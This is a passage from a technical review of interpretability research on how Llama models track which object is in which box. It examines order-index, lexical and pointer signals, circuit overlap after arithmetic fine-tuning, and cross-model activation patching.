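The retrieval strategy is the finding most likely to be general. In Llama models of very different sizes, an order signal reaches the final token before the answer word does. This happens in stories as well as lists, and whether or not the text changes what a box contains. Llama-3.1-8B is the least certain case, mostly because the evidence on how its attention heads use the signal is mixed.

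The head groups recur too, but the studies are not fully independent on this point. Tang and colleagues and Oh and Demberg both used the search procedure from the LLaMA-7B study, and Oh and Demberg also used that study's groups to help interpret their own. Because the procedure works backwards in stages, it always returns a chain of groups, even in a model with no natural boundaries between them. Groups with the same letter can also have different roles. Group B mainly passes on a position in LLaMA-7B, but it selects the place to read from in the swap circuit.

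Comparing heads one by one makes sense only for models that started from the same weights. Head numbers are arbitrary, so head 3 in layer 21 of LLaMA-7B has no special connection with head 3 in layer 21 of a model that Meta trained separately. Even within CodeLlama-13B, the early stages use mostly different heads for "is in" and "put" sentences.

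## How much of the model's behaviour does the order index explain?

Patching can show that an order index reaches the final token and affects the answer, but not that it is the only signal there. Other signals that normally point to the same object might also reach that token, and much of the model's accuracy could come from them. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger argue in *Mixing Mechanisms* that this happens. They tested nine instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, mostly on lists of 20 clauses.

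### Three signals that usually agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe two signals besides the order index. A lexical signal carries the word named in the question, and the model uses it to find the clause containing that word. A reflexive signal is a direct pointer to the answer's token in the text, but isn't yet the word that the model will output.

On an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. This pair of prompts separates them:

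| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | bottle, Box C | pen, Box A | ball, Box Q | rock, Box N | Which box is the rock in? | N |
| Alternate | bottle, Box Q | ball, Box A | pen, Box C | rock, Box N | Which box is the pen in? | C |

The researchers took the residual stream at the final token of the alternate prompt and patched it into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each signal then leads to a different box in the original list:

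- The order index means "third", which leads to Box Q.
- The lexical signal means "pen", which leads to Box A.
- The reflexive signal points to "C", which leads to Box C.

If the patch does nothing, the answer stays at Box N.

Word order may explain why the model needs the reflexive signal as well as the lexical one. In "the pen is in Box A", the box comes last, so the token "A" can store a copy of "pen", and the model can find "A" by searching for "pen". A question about what Box A contains is harder, because "pen" comes too early to store the label. The proposed solution is that the model copies a pointer from "pen" to "A" while reading the list. When "A" appears in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "A", passes it to the final token and uses it to attend to "pen". Consistent with this, the reflexive signal was stronger when the answer came first in its clause,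 and the lexical signal was stronger when the answer came last.

An answer of "Box C" after patching could also mean that the final token already held the letter C. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used alternate prompts whose answers didn't appear in the original text. If the patch carried the word itself, the model should have output it anyway, but gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, fell back on position. When they patched one layer later, the model output the absent word, so it can give an answer that isn't in the text.

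### Twenty clauses

With 20 clauses, the order index controlled gemma-2-2b-it's answers almost alone when it pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, only about 20% of answers matched it exactly, and the lexical and reflexive signals explained many of the others. Some answers matched none of the three signals but clustered around the position the order index indicated, so the index still influences answers in the middle of the list, though less precisely.

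The blurring got worse when Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the text to up to about 10,000 tokens by putting filler sentences between the clauses. The lexical signal weakened, and almost no positional information remained in the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

They then tried to predict the model's whole output distribution from the three signals. Suppose that the order index points to clause $i_P$, the lexical signal to $i_L$ and the reflexive signal to $i_R$. Their formula for the logit of the candidate answer in clause $i$ is

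$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_L[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_R[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the indicated place, whose width depends on that place. The other two terms each raise the logit of a single clause. The task was about who played which music on which instrument. The researchers fitted the weights to gemma-2-2b-it's average outputs for 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and kept the rest for validation and testing. The scores below are one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 means the predicted and actual distributions are identical.

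| Signals in the formula | Answer first in clause | Answer second | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All but lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All but reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| All but position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, blurred | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None (uniform guess) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

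On average, the full mixture scores 0.95 and exact position 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for a uniform guess. Exact position is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it puts all its probability on one clause, so it gets no credit when the model chooses a neighbouring one. It also has no fitted weights, while the mixture has 44. When its probability is blurred across neighbouring clauses, position alone averages 0.76. Removing position from the mixture lowers the score more than removing any other signal, but when the answer comes first in its clause, as in the seven-box task, removing the reflexive signal lowers it almost as much.

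The scores also describe an artificial situation, in which patching has made the signals disagree, so they do not measure the share of ordinary questions that an order index could answer. The researchers' slides, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, report that accuracy stays above 98% as lists grow, even though the model relies less on position. An account based only on exact position would predict nearly all of those answers correctly, and so would one based only on the lexical signal.

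### The Llama models

The appendix charts for Llama-3.1-8B and 70B show the same pattern as gemma-2-2b-it, with position dominant at the ends of the list and a mixture in the middle. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, give figures for both models. They used the same kind of patching on 20-item lists and pooled the results from 29 combinations of task and question:

| What the answer followed | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
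|---|---|---|
| Order index | 24.1% | 28.8% |
| Lexical signal | 23.1% | 16.7% |
| Reflexive signal | 17.4% | 10.8% |
| None of the three | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| Unchanged | 8.0% | 15.2% |

Position is the largest single influence in both models, but in the 8B model the other two signals together account for more answers. Some of the answers that followed none of the three signals were probably near misses caused by a blurred order index. Even if all of them were, position would account for only 52% of answers in the 8B model and 57% in the 70B model. These averages cover the whole list, so they don't show how the ends differ from the middle.

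This ranking depends on the design of the model. Position was the largest of the three signals in all 13 models that apply rotary position embeddings (a way of building token positions into queries and keys) the same way in every layer, but in none of the nine that vary this from layer to layer. LLaMA-7B has the uniform design, while Llama 4 varies it. Enouen and Galhotra did not test Llama 4, so their Llama-3.1 results may not apply to it.

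A controlled comparison of small models trained with the same settings supports the idea that the design itself matters. Interleaving layers that attend only to nearby tokens, and removing the embeddings from the layers that attend to the whole text, cut the ratio of positional to other answers from 0.30 to 0.14. The accuracy of linear probes at identifying an answer's place in the list from its token also fell from 95% to 83%.

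Neither study tested a Llama model on fewer than 20 clauses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of clauses from 3 to 20 only for gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it. In both models, position had less influence on answers about the middle of the list as the number of clauses grew. Padding the shorter lists to the same number of tokens changed little, so the number of clauses mattered more than the length of the text. A model should therefore rely more on position with seven clauses than with 20. However, the models in these tests had to name the last item in the clause, which is the reverse of the seven-box task.

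### Could the seven-box tests have missed a pointer?

Because the object comes before its box in the text, the main alternative to an order index in LLaMA-7B is a reflexive pointer. The known circuit is consistent with both. A pointer would pass from "apple" to the box label "F" beside it, then to the "F" in the question, and then to the final token, where a value fetcher would use it to attend to "apple". Path patching found this same route.

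Blocking attention doesn't distinguish a reflexive pointer from an order index. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the label in the question to the same label in the list and the token after it, gemma-2-2b-it's accuracy fell to 6%. They interpret this as evidence for a reflexive pointer, but an order index would have to pass through the same attention link.

The three DCM tests on LLaMA-7B also leave the question open because of the words Prakash and colleagues chose. In their position test, the alternate prompt's answer is "computer" and the target is "cross". The original list contains no computer, so a pointer to "computer" would have no match. When patching changes the answer to "cross", an order index is therefore a better explanation than a pointer. But the test would not detect a pointer if the same heads also carried one.

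The object test has the same limitation. Its target, "cup", is also missing from the original list, so a pointer couldn't produce it. The value fetchers pass this test, which shows that they supply the word itself. The position detectors and transmitters fail it, so they don't supply the word, but they could still be passing on a pointer to it.

The position test would be more informative if the third box in the alternate list held the pot, which is second in the original list, and the question asked about that box. An order index would then lead to "cross", while a pointer would lead to "pot". Prakash and colleagues didn't test this kind of conflict, so their results don't show which signal would determine the answer.

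The low transfer scores in their perturbation tests, at most 0.38, also don't measure how much a pointer contributes. Their printed examples again use alternate answers that are missing from the original list. Removing the pointer's target in this way in gemma-2-2b-it left a blurred positional signal, and the model's answers were spread around the indicated position. LLaMA-7B may do the same, and the scores would miss nearby answers because they count only exact matches. The heads that the researchers left unpatched could also have preserved the original answer.

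A pointer might help explain the structure readers, because they act at the box label in the list, where the model would have to collect a pointer to the object. In gemma-2-2b-it, the pointers at these tokens were active in layers 6 to 12, earlier than the positional and lexical information. This explanation is only a guess for LLaMA-7B, and its structure readers matter much less than the other groups.

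### What retrieval by order index can still claim

There is strong evidence that position affects the answer, including the position test on LLaMA-7B and Dai and colleagues' edits along the order direction in Llama-2-7B. All seven objects were present in those experiments, so a pointer to the original object could have competed with the order index. But Dai and colleagues' edits were large and don't show how much the model normally relies on that direction.

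Position also helps predict when models make mistakes. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) compared an item's position in the list with a geometric measure of how much the items' representations overlap. Position alone predicted errors in seven models with an AUROC of 0.593 to 0.843, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap measure raised the AUROC by less than 0.005.

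An item's place in the list did not predict which wrong answer the model would give. The model wrongly answered with neighbouring items no more often than chance, although a blurred order index should make them the most likely mistakes. Place in the list could affect errors for other reasons, so this result supports an order index less strongly than the patching experiments do.

Other signals also contribute in newer Llama models. In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct heads that Lee and colleagues studied, attention depended on the object's name as well as on order, which is consistent with the heads combining a lexical signal with an order index.

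The experiments support the claim that LLaMA-7B's position detectors and transmitters carry an order index, which helps determine which object the value fetchers supply. Position probably matters more in the model's seven-clause lists than in lists of 20, especially for the first and last boxes. The experiments don't establish that LLaMA-7B retrieves objects by order index alone, or what share of its correct answers depends on one.

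## Do fine-tuned models use the same circuit?

A fine-tuned model could use "the same circuit" as LLaMA-7B in three senses. The same attention heads could perform the lookup, those heads could still carry the same information, or the model could still find the object by its order index. Prakash and colleagues argue for all three, but one can hold without the others. For example, fine-tuning might move the same strategy to different heads, or keep the heads and change the information they carry.

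### How big are the gains?

Prakash and colleagues tested each model on 500 prompts:

| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.021 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.021 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.017 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.017 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out formulas for judging whether such differences could be due to chance. An accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions has the standard error in the last column, and the difference between models A and B has a standard error that combines the two:

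$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

Vicuna-7B's gain over LLaMA-7B is 0.01, with a combined error of 0.030. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.07, so these results don't show that Vicuna is any better. For the two arithmetic models, the gain is 0.16, with a combined error of 0.027 and an interval from about 0.11 to 0.21.

These formulas assume that the models answered different questions. If they all answered the same 500, a prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably give smaller errors and make the arithmetic gain even clearer. It is unlikely to show that Vicuna's gain is real, because that gain is only about five prompts.

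Prakash and colleagues write in their slides, about Vicuna's result, that "RLHF doesn't improve it much". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Vicuna's developers instead trained it to imitate shared conversations, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF.

The standard errors account only for the choice of prompts, and another training run on the same data might produce a somewhat different model. But Goat and FLoat reached the same accuracy with different training methods, so a lucky training run is a less likely explanation for that accuracy.

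### Running LLaMA-7B's circuit in the tuned models

Prakash and colleagues took the 72 nodes of LLaMA-7B's circuit and mean-ablated every other head in each tuned model. They didn't adjust the circuit in any way:

| Model | Full model | LLaMA-7B's circuit | Faithfulness | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
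| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The circuit's shortfall of 0.02 in Vicuna is within sampling error. Neither this test nor the model's accuracy provides evidence that fine-tuning on conversations changed the lookup.

The faithfulness scores of 0.89 and 0.88 for the arithmetic models mostly reflect accuracy that LLaMA-7B already had. Its accuracy of 0.66 is 80% of the tuned models' 0.82, so a circuit that showed none of the gain from fine-tuning would still score 0.80. With only these 72 nodes, Goat and FLoat are 7 and 6 points more accurate than LLaMA-7B, compared with 16 points for the full models. More than half of the gain therefore depends on heads outside LLaMA-7B's circuit. Prakash and colleagues also conclude that the tuned models need additional components to reach their full accuracy.

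A circuit may not work outside the setting where researchers found it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits failed to transfer between two variants of an entity-binding task, even within one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On one variant, the variant's own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, while the other variant's circuit had only 39%. By comparison, LLaMA-7B's circuit transfers well.

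### Is the tuned circuit a superset?

Prakash and colleagues also searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch. Each search produced 175 nodes, in the same four groups at the same token positions. The circuits are similar partly because the searches followed the same steps as in LLaMA-7B. Both circuits work well in either model. Goat's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.99 in Goat and 0.96 in FLoat, and FLoat's has a faithfulness of 1.00 in FLoat and 0.93 in Goat.

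The overlap with LLaMA-7B's circuit varies by group:

| Group | Nodes in LLaMA-7B's circuit | Also in Goat's | Also in FLoat's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, value fetcher | 40 | 27 | 27 |
| B, position transmitter | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| C, position detector | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| D, structure reader | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 54 | 54 |

Prakash and colleagues call the tuned circuits "approximately a superset" of LLaMA-7B's circuit. Each tuned circuit contains 75% of the 72 nodes in LLaMA-7B's, whereas a true superset would contain all of them. The description fits groups B and D well but fits group A poorly, because a third of that group's heads are missing. One of the heads missing from FLoat's circuit is L21H3, the example value fetcher in LLaMA-7B.

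Prakash and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the original and fine-tuned models use "the same circuit", but in the paper itself they write "primarily the same circuit". The overlap between the models' circuits supports the more cautious wording.

An overlap of 54 nodes is still far more than chance would produce. If each group of heads in Goat's circuit were chosen at random from the layers where that group's heads occur, Goat's circuit would share about seven nodes with LLaMA-7B's. Prakash and colleagues also report that most of the heads with the largest effects in LLaMA-7B remain highly influential after fine-tuning.

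Some of the mismatch comes from how the search sorts heads into groups. Five of LLaMA-7B's value fetchers are in Goat's group B instead of group A, though both groups act at the same token. Counting them raises the overlap with Goat from 54 to 59 heads. One of the five is L14H13, whose role as a value fetcher already looked doubtful in Haklay and colleagues' checks. Only one head changes groups this way in FLoat's circuit.

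#### How much overlap should we expect?

In the published head lists, Goat's and FLoat's circuits share 113 of their 175 nodes (65%), even though both models were fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B on the same arithmetic data. The search therefore gives rather different lists even for two closely related models, so the LLaMA-7B nodes missing from the tuned circuits are weak evidence that tuning replaced anything.

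Repeating a search in a single model can also produce different circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly searched for circuits on resampled versions of the same data. They compared the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across the two sets, so identical circuits score 1. The average across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version was 0.56.

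Méloux and colleagues compared connections rather than heads and used a faster, approximate search method, so their figure isn't a direct baseline for the box task. But it shows why running only one search per model is a problem, and Prakash and colleagues don't report how much LLaMA-7B's circuit would change with another set of 300 prompts.

The circuits' different sizes also make their overlap hard to interpret. The Jaccard index for LLaMA-7B's and Goat's circuits is 0.28, but it couldn't have exceeded 0.41 even if Goat's circuit had contained all of LLaMA-7B's. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, avoided this problem by comparing equal numbers of heads. They studied what models do when a prompt contradicts a learned fact, for example by stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

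Instruction tuning reduced how often Llama-3.2-3B followed the false statement, from 68% of cases to 26%. Yet mostly the same heads remained important, with a Jaccard index between 0.60 and 0.82 in the three model families tested. Suppressing the heads that favoured the prompt made both the original and the tuned models follow the prompt less. This supports the idea that tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot while the model still relies on mostly the same heads, although neither the task nor the training resembles the arithmetic case.

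#### Same heads, different connections

A fine-tuned model can keep the same heads but connect them differently. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, present their results as a contrast to the box study. They tuned models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. Tuning all the weights of Pythia-1.4B, for example, raised its accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18% to 79%. When they compared circuits from successive stages of tuning, the components were fairly stable, but the connections changed at two to three times the rate.

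Pandere and colleagues also found less overlap in connections than in heads, with Jaccard indexes of 0.39 to 0.61. In the box task, Prakash and colleagues found the same kinds of links in the tuned models, but they can't rule out a similar change in individual connections because their overlap counts and faithfulness tests cover only heads. But the results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent change in connections is noise from the circuit search.

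Individual neurons in the MLPs seem to overlap even less. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), only 8% to 29% of the neurons in a circuit were the same before and after instruction tuning. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that neuron-level circuits mostly use different neurons from one input to the next, even within a single model and task. The low overlap after tuning may therefore result as much from comparing individual neurons as from the tuning itself. Goat's gain didn't require any change to the MLP weights.

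### Did tuning add heads?

Prakash and colleagues infer from the larger circuits that tuning added components to the original one. However, they started with more than twice as many candidates in the tuned models:

| Group | LLaMA-7B: candidates | LLaMA-7B: kept | Goat and FLoat: candidates | Goat: kept | FLoat: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 80 | 68 | 68 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
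| C | 25 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 90 | 72 | 200 | 175 | 175 |

Pruning removed only 20% of the 90 candidate nodes in LLaMA-7B and 12.5% of the candidates in the tuned models, so the size of each final circuit depended largely on how many candidates it started with.

The problem is clearest in Group D. All five candidates in LLaMA-7B survived pruning, which suggests that a longer candidate list would have yielded more structure readers. Group D also accounts for 34 of the 103 extra nodes in Goat's circuit, more than any other group. Those 34 heads may already have performed the same function in LLaMA-7B.

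In their study of swapped boxes, Oh and Demberg instead used the same starting numbers in every model, 145 candidates in total, and pruning reduced these to 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still choose the starting numbers, but keeping them fixed makes the remaining circuits easier to compare. Prakash and colleagues could have tested their inference by also starting from 200 candidates in LLaMA-7B, but they don't report doing so.

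There is also some direct evidence that at least some of the additional heads were already useful before tuning, because Goat's larger circuit does better than LLaMA-7B's own circuit when run inside the original LLaMA-7B.

The same difficulty affects other claims about new heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) identifies "emergent" heads as those active in a reasoning model after further training but not in its baseline, and tests their importance by setting their outputs to zero. This test can show that a head matters in the trained model, but not that it did nothing before, since it may have contributed in the baseline but fallen below the threshold for inclusion.

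#### What the completeness tests add

The completeness tests suggest a different way in which the tuned models may have changed. Prakash and colleagues removed each group in turn from the circuit and from the full model:

| Nodes removed | Goat: circuit | Goat: full model | FLoat: circuit | FLoat: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Random sets (average) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
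| A, value fetcher | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| B, position transmitter | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| C, position detector | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| D, structure reader | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

They describe the Goat and FLoat circuits as nearly complete except for group A. That fits Goat better than FLoat, whose gaps for groups C and D are 0.12 and 0.11. The gap for group B is 0.02 in Goat and 0.04 in FLoat, compared with 0.21 in LLaMA-7B. The LLaMA-7B search may have stopped too early and missed some position transmitters, which would explain the difference.

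Without its 68 value fetchers, FLoat still answers 51% of the questions correctly, and Goat 41%. LLaMA-7B answers only 19% correctly after losing 40. The number of candidate heads each model started with can't explain this difference, because the tuned models lost more heads and still did better. After tuning, heads outside the circuit are evidently better at supplying the right object. They could have learned to do this during tuning, or they could be old backup heads that now receive a clearer signal about which position to attend to.

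### Do the heads still do the same job?

To compare the heads' functions across models, Prakash and colleagues repeated the patching tests in the tuned models on the heads that DCM had selected in LLaMA-7B. In all four models, group A mainly supplied the object, and groups B and C mainly passed on its place in the list.

The position tests gave similar scores in LLaMA-7B, Vicuna and Goat, and higher ones in FLoat. Group A did better on the object test in all the tuned models, improving by 20% in Goat. But Goat also makes fewer mistakes on the alternate prompts, so whatever the reason for its better accuracy, its value fetchers will more often have the right object to pass on. The higher object score therefore doesn't by itself show that tuning improved the value fetchers.

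Prakash and colleagues then trained new DCM masks on the Goat and FLoat circuits:

| Group and test | Selected in LLaMA-7B | Selected in Goat | Selected in FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, object | 40 of 40 | 56 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| B, order index | 5 of 7 | 15 of 28 | 13 of 29 |
| C, order index | 14 of 20 | 18 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| D, none identified | – | – | – |
| Share of circuit | 82% | 51% | 54% |

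They conclude that the additional components perform "the exact same functionality" as the original ones. The counts support this for each group as a whole, but not for every head in it. About half of the heads in each tuned circuit have no identified function, including all of group D and roughly half of groups B and C. These heads may do a little of the same work, or they may do something the tests didn't look for.

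The evidence is therefore better for the shared heads than for the additional ones. But even the shared heads could have changed in ways that these tests would miss. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), the same heads carried a binding signal before and after instruction tuning, and the signal was stronger after. But their role also seemed to shift away from retrieving knowledge and towards controlling whether the model treated different cultural identities differently. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) finds that original and instruction-tuned models share many connections, but cautions that overlap alone doesn't show shared function.

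### Do the models still use the order index?

For the tuned models to use the same strategy, an order index must reach the final token and help select the object, whichever heads carry it. The patching tests support this in all three models. In the completeness tests, Goat and FLoat fall to about chance without group B, the position transmitters, so whatever those heads carry is essential to their answers.

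Dai and colleagues provide independent support, since their edits along the order direction also moved FLoat's answers through the list.

These patching tests, though, can't detect a reflexive pointer to the object, just as they couldn't in LLaMA-7B. Arithmetic tuning could have changed how much the models rely on such a pointer without affecting these results.

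## Where in the circuit does the gain from arithmetic tuning arise?

Arithmetic tuning raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%. The gain could come from a clearer order index, from heads that use the index better, or from changes outside the circuit. Prakash and colleagues tried to locate its source by moving activations from the tuned models into LLaMA-7B, one group of heads at a time. They call this method cross-model activation patching (CMAP).

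### Moving head outputs between models

Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts, so it shows what a head carries about the prompt. CMAP uses two models and one prompt, so any effect must come from differences between the models' weights. For Goat's position transmitters, it works like this:

1. Run Goat-7B on a box prompt and store the outputs of its position transmitters at the final token.
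2. Run LLaMA-7B on the same prompt, but overwrite the outputs of the same heads at that token with the stored ones.
3. Let the rest of LLaMA-7B compute as usual, and check whether it now gives the right object.

"The same heads" means heads with the same layer and number. For groups A, B and C, Prakash and colleagues patched only the heads that DCM had selected in the tuned models' circuits. They patched every head in group D because they didn't know what the group does.

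| Group | Heads patched from Goat | Heads patched from FLoat | LLaMA-7B's accuracy after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, value fetcher | 56 | 60 | Rises to the tuned models' level, 0.82 |
| B, position transmitter | 15 | 13 | Rises substantially above 0.66, but less than with group A |
| C, position detector | 18 | 22 | No gain reported |
| D, structure reader | 39 | 38 | No gain reported |

At least 29 of Goat's 56 patched value fetchers and at least nine of its 15 patched transmitters are not in the corresponding group in LLaMA-7B, so the results don't show whether the gain comes from the shared heads or the additional ones. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both contribute.

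Prakash and colleagues take LLaMA-7B's improvement with the imported activations as evidence that the two models' activations are compatible. If tuning had changed the directions or the scale that the heads use to represent "third" or "apple", LLaMA-7B's later layers couldn't have used the imported activations, and its accuracy would probably have fallen.

This is less surprising for Goat's value fetchers than for FLoat's, because Goat and LLaMA-7B have identical MLPs and the outputs feed into components largely like Goat's own, whereas FLoat's tuning could change every weight. The transmitters are also a demanding test, since LLaMA-7B's own value fetchers must turn the imported signal into a query.

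The lack of gain for groups C and D is harder to interpret. The detectors in the tuned models may be no better than LLaMA-7B's, or they may send a better signal that LLaMA-7B's untuned transmitters don't pass on.

### Value fetchers inherit every earlier improvement

Prakash and colleagues conclude that the tuned value fetchers encode "an enhanced representation of the correct object". But the value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs also depend on the components before them.

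If tuning had improved only the position detectors and left the value fetchers' weights unchanged, Goat's value fetchers would still receive a better order index, so they would attend to the right object and output the right word more often. Copying their outputs into LLaMA-7B would then reproduce the whole improvement, even though none of it arose in the value fetchers.

If one copied Goat's entire residual stream at the final token after the last layer into LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-7B would give nearly the same answers as Goat, but the experiment would not show where the gain arose. Patching the 56 heads that supply most of the object information has a similar, though less extreme, limitation.

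In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) identify this as a general limitation of activation patching. Patching an activation replaces everything that had flowed into that point, so researchers can't tell whether a component computes something new or passes on earlier results.

Two studies of other kinds of tuning show how misleading this can be. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions on instructions such as answering entirely in capital letters. They moved activations between the models on the same input, as in CMAP, and separately moved only a component's weights. Moving activations mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while moving weights identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the attention heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered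 little of it, so the heads seemed to relay a signal that began elsewhere.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar separation when models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. In two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, the activations that transferred the change were at tokens after the text. Patching can therefore succeed far downstream of the weights that changed.

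The value fetcher result still rules out the possibility that tuning helped only by silencing heads outside the circuit that push wrong objects directly into the output. In that case, LLaMA-7B should not have improved, because the patch would have left those heads active. It reached the tuned models' accuracy with all its other heads in place, so it didn't need any further change after the value fetchers.

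### The position transmitters are better evidence

When Goat's position transmitters replace LLaMA-7B's, LLaMA-7B still does most of the final lookup. Its value fetchers compute their queries with untuned weights, match them against untuned keys and copy an untuned representation of the object. If they now retrieve "apple" more often, the improvement must come from the transmitters' signal. Most of what the transmitters are known to carry is an order index, so this is fairly direct evidence that the tuned models produce a better one.

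The tuned index could be "better" in two ways. It might be right more often, for example by pointing to the third clause when LLaMA-7B wrongly points to the fourth. Or it might point to the same clause more strongly, so that other signals at the final token are less likely to override it. Prakash and colleagues call the information "augmented", which fits either reading.

The transmitters' output also reflects improvements in the detectors and structure readers, so the gain could have begun before group B. The transmitter result is therefore stronger evidence of what kind of information improved than of where the improvement arose.

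The patched heads in group B may also include some from group A. Five of LLaMA-7B's value fetchers count as transmitters in Goat, and one of them, L15H13, also counts as one in FLoat. If any of these five were among the patched transmitters, they might have delivered some object information directly. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because DCM selected the transmitters for carrying position.

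The improvement in Goat may depend largely on its additional transmitters. In the patching tests within each model, Goat's position detectors and transmitters scored about the same as LLaMA-7B's on the position test, which seems inconsistent with a better order index. But that test used the five transmitters that DCM had selected in LLaMA-7B, whereas CMAP used the 15 selected in Goat. FLoat did better with the original five too, so the same explanation need not hold for both models.

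### Sharper attention or a better copy

The tuned value fetchers may produce better outputs because they attend more strongly to the right object or because they copy more useful information from it. CMAP transfers both effects together, but the structure of an attention head makes it possible to separate them.

Let $L$ stand for LLaMA-7B and $G$ for Goat, and let $A_j$ be a head's attention from the final token to token $j$. Researchers could build two hybrid outputs for every value fetcher:

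$$o_{\text{attention}} = W_O^{L} \sum_j A_j^{G}\, v_j^{L}, \qquad o_{\text{copy}} = W_O^{G} \sum_j A_j^{L}\, v_j^{G}$$

The first hybrid uses Goat's attention with LLaMA-7B's copying, and the second uses LLaMA-7B's attention with Goat's copying. The gain comes mainly from choosing the right object if the first hybrid brings LLaMA-7B's accuracy close to 0.82, and mainly from copying it if the second does.

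Sharper attention could mean that the value fetchers read the index better or that they receive a better index. To test the first explanation, researchers could put Goat's query and key matrices into LLaMA-7B's value fetchers and leave everything else unchanged. Any gain would then have to come from how those heads read the index. Putting Goat's weights into groups B, C and D, but not A, would test whether a better index produces the gain.

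Nief and colleagues developed a way to make such swaps only at chosen tokens. They tuned models on facts about invented films, then used the tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the rest. Using the tuned weights at the first actor's name and the final token recovered nearly all of the tuned performance, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. This method would suit the box circuit because its nodes are also heads at particular tokens. Goat would be especially convenient to test because tuning changed only the matrices in its attention heads.

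More broadly, the gain could arise while the model reads the list or when it answers the question. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged the stored keys and values of earlier tokens between original and tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the stored keys and values, but skills such as extracting structured records mostly didn't, and seemed to depend on the tuned weights when the model answered. If Goat's box skill follows that pattern, most of its gain should arise at the final token. But Loos and Eberle trained their models directly on the skills they tested, whereas Goat was never trained on the box task.

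Prakash and colleagues have published their code, including a notebook for the full CMAP experiment, so these tests could build on it.

### Running the tuned circuits in the base model

The reverse approach keeps LLaMA-7B's own weights and activations but limits which heads contribute. Prakash and colleagues kept the 175 nodes of Goat's circuit in LLaMA-7B and mean-ablated all the others, which raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.77. Using FLoat's circuit instead gave 0.69.

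| Nodes kept | In LLaMA-7B | In Goat-7B | In FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-7B's circuit | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Goat's circuit | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FLoat's circuit | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

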